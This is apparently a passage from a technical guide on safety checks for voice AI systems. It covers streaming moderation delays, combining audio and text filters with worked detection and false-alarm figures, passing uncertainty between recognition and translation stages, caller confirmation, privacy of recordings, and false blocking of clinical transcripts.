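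Cloud services let developers choose whether to hold text for a safety check or send it before the check finishes. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds text until the scan is done, and an alternative that sends text immediately and scans it in the background. The background mode can let harmful text through, and it cannot mask personal information. Microsoft offers a similar choice for text models. In its background mode, the warning arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

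For a cascade that reads such text aloud, the start of the reply is the riskiest part. A voice speaking 150 words a minute reads about 15 characters per second, while a model writing 50 tokens per second produces about 200. In the worst case, Microsoft's warning about the opening words arrives after 1,000 characters, or five seconds. By then the caller has heard about 75 characters, enough for a short harmful sentence. The system would have much more time to stop a harmful sentence near the end of the reply. OpenAI's toolkit for voice agents checks every 100 characters by default. At the same speeds, the caller would have heard about seven characters by the first check, plus whatever plays while the check runs.

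Checking early also means judging unfinished sentences. The German *Ich bringe ihn um* means "I'm going to kill him", but *Ich bringe ihn um acht zur Schule* means "I'm taking him to school at eight". A filter that runs as soon as the caller says *um* could raise a false alarm, so it is safer to wait for the end of the sentence.

A developer could use a filler phrase to hide some of the wait while a safety check finishes. Liu and colleagues' system plays phrases like "Let me check this for you" while it waits for other software, but Liu and colleagues did not test this with safety checks.

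### Combining an audio check with a text check

In the worked example from earlier, the English filter flags 823 of 1,000 harmful utterances and 3,256 of 99,000 harmless ones. Suppose the developer adds an audio check with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and flags an utterance when either check objects. If the errors of the two checks are independent, the combined rates are:

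detection = 1 − (1 − 0.823)(1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.947

false alarms = 1 − (1 − 0.0329)(1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.0426

| Rule | Harmful utterances flagged | Harmless utterances flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text check only | 823 | 3,256 | 20% |
| Either check, independent errors | 947 | 4,214 | 18% |
| Either check, but the audio check finds no new harm | 823 | 4,214 | 16% |
| Both checks, independent errors | 576 | 33 | 95% |

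The third row shows what happens if the audio check misses every harmful utterance that the text check misses. All 700 of its detections are then among the 823 that the text check already flagged, so the developer gains nothing except 958 more false alarms. Let d be the text check's detection rate and c the share of its misses that the audio check catches. The combined detection rate is:

d + (1 − d)c

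If the two checks' errors are independent, c is 70%, the same as the audio check's overall detection rate. In practice it is probably lower. The text check misses 177 harmful utterances in the example. In about 86 of them, recognition or translation removed the harm. In the other 91, the text still looked harmful but the filter failed to flag it, perhaps because the threat was indirect. An audio check avoids the translation errors but may miss indirect threats just as often. If it catches 70% of the 86 and 20% of the 91, the two checks together catch 901 harmful utterances instead of 947.

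A developer should therefore measure c directly by running the audio check on recordings that the text check missed. A high overall detection rate could come entirely from obvious threats that both checks catch.

The system can also respond differently depending on whether one or both checks flag an utterance. If it acts immediately only when both do, it acts on 576 harmful utterances and 33 harmless ones. That leaves about 4,550 utterances that only one check flagged, 371 of them harmful. Reviewing these by hand at 30 seconds each would take 38 hours. Kang and colleagues' rules allow for this kind of sorting, since each can allow a clip, block it or send it for review.

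### What to do when a stage is uncertain

Each stage of a cascade normally passes on a single text without indicating how uncertain it is. Stages could pass on the uncertainty too, but researchers have tested most ways of doing this for accuracy, not safety.

A recogniser's confidence score is the easiest signal to obtain, and a low score is a good reason to check a transcript further. But a high score does not show that the transcript is safe, since many of the taboo words transcribed by mistake in the YouTube Kids study had high scores.

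A filter could also score several candidate transcripts instead of one. If P(w) is the recogniser's probability for candidate w and s(w) is the filter's harm score for it, the expected harm score is:

Σ P(w) × s(w), over all candidates

Suppose the recogniser gives "I'm going to bill him" a probability of 70% and "I'm going to kill him" 30%, and the safety filter scores them 0.01 and 0.95 for harm. Checking only the more likely transcript gives a score of 0.01, but weighting both scores by probability gives 0.29, which could be enough to trigger a closer check. Using multiple candidates has improved translation, but its benefit for safety filters is only an inference. The method would fail if the recogniser's bias towards common phrases had pushed the true wording far down the list.

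Comparing two independent transcripts might reveal such cases. OpenAI tells developers to treat a caller's transcript as a rough guide, because the voice model may have interpreted the speech differently. In an example from *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the recogniser produced "I had otoo accident", but the voice model correctly interpreted the words as "auto accident". The guide shows how to have the voice model produce its own transcript. In its examples, this cost 3 to 5 times as much as ordinary transcription for the latest turn alone, and 16 to 22 times as much with the whole conversation as context. A safety system could run further checks whenever the two transcripts differ, but the guide recommends the method only for accuracy.

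Translation quality estimation has more evidence behind it. Tests by Ropers and colleagues showed that it can catch a translation unrelated to its source but is poor at judging how serious an error is, so a good score does not prove that the translation kept a "not". MinTox, the fix for added toxicity, is one of the few methods tested directly on a safety problem.

The system can settle some doubts by asking the caller. OpenAI's guide includes sample instructions for an insurance agent that repeats policy numbers, restates each yes-or-no answer and asks the caller to confirm a summary before it submits the claim. Restating the answers could reveal that the system had reversed one, which a filter would probably miss. But this depends on how well the agent confirms details, and the commercial agents in Ray and Barres's test usually failed to correct a wrong detail even after checking it with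 the caller.

User confirmation matters most before the system takes an action. OpenAI's toolkit can pause before the model uses a tool and let the user approve or reject the request. The confirmation request should describe the action, because reading back the transcript would let the user catch a recognition error but not a later translation error. For a bank transfer, a screen could show the amount in digits, which need no translation. Confirmation is less useful for checking whether a user made a threat, because someone who did can deny it.

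Human reviewers need the original recording and a good knowledge of the language. Listening can quickly expose harm gain, as it did in the YouTube Kids study, but it rarely exposes harm loss, because a threat transcribed as a harmless sentence is unlikely to reach a reviewer. Some live systems also delete audio as they go, so the recording may no longer exist.

### Privacy and false blocking

Recordings are more sensitive than transcripts because they contain the caller's voice and sometimes those of other people, who may not know that a service is recording them. OpenAI's toolkit does not keep audio in its local conversation history unless the developer turns this on. For the real-user tests of GPT-Live, the company used only recordings that people had chosen to share, and took steps to remove personal information.

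A service could limit the intrusion by keeping only flagged recordings, and only for a short time. In the worked example with two independent checks, it would keep 5,161 of 100,000 utterances but delete the 53 harmful ones that both checks missed. Keeping a random 1% of unflagged audio would add about 950 recordings, of which an average of only about 0.5 would be harmful. Measuring harm loss from live traffic would therefore require keeping a lot of innocent conversation. The developer would learn more from test recordings by paid volunteers, and would invade fewer people's privacy.

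More checks also block more legitimate content, and not all of this false blocking comes from recognition or translation errors. Müller (2025) complained in *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, that the safety filter was blocking legitimate transcriptions in clinical psychology. Clinicians have to document what patients tell them about self-harm, so even a perfect transcript can trigger the filter. Developers of clinical transcription products need a filter that takes the setting into account, or a separate policy for clinical users.

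The response to a flag should depend on the system's confidence and on how much harm a mistake would do. Showing a crisis line to a caller who does not need it does little harm, but ending the call because of a misheard word could leave someone without help in an emergency.
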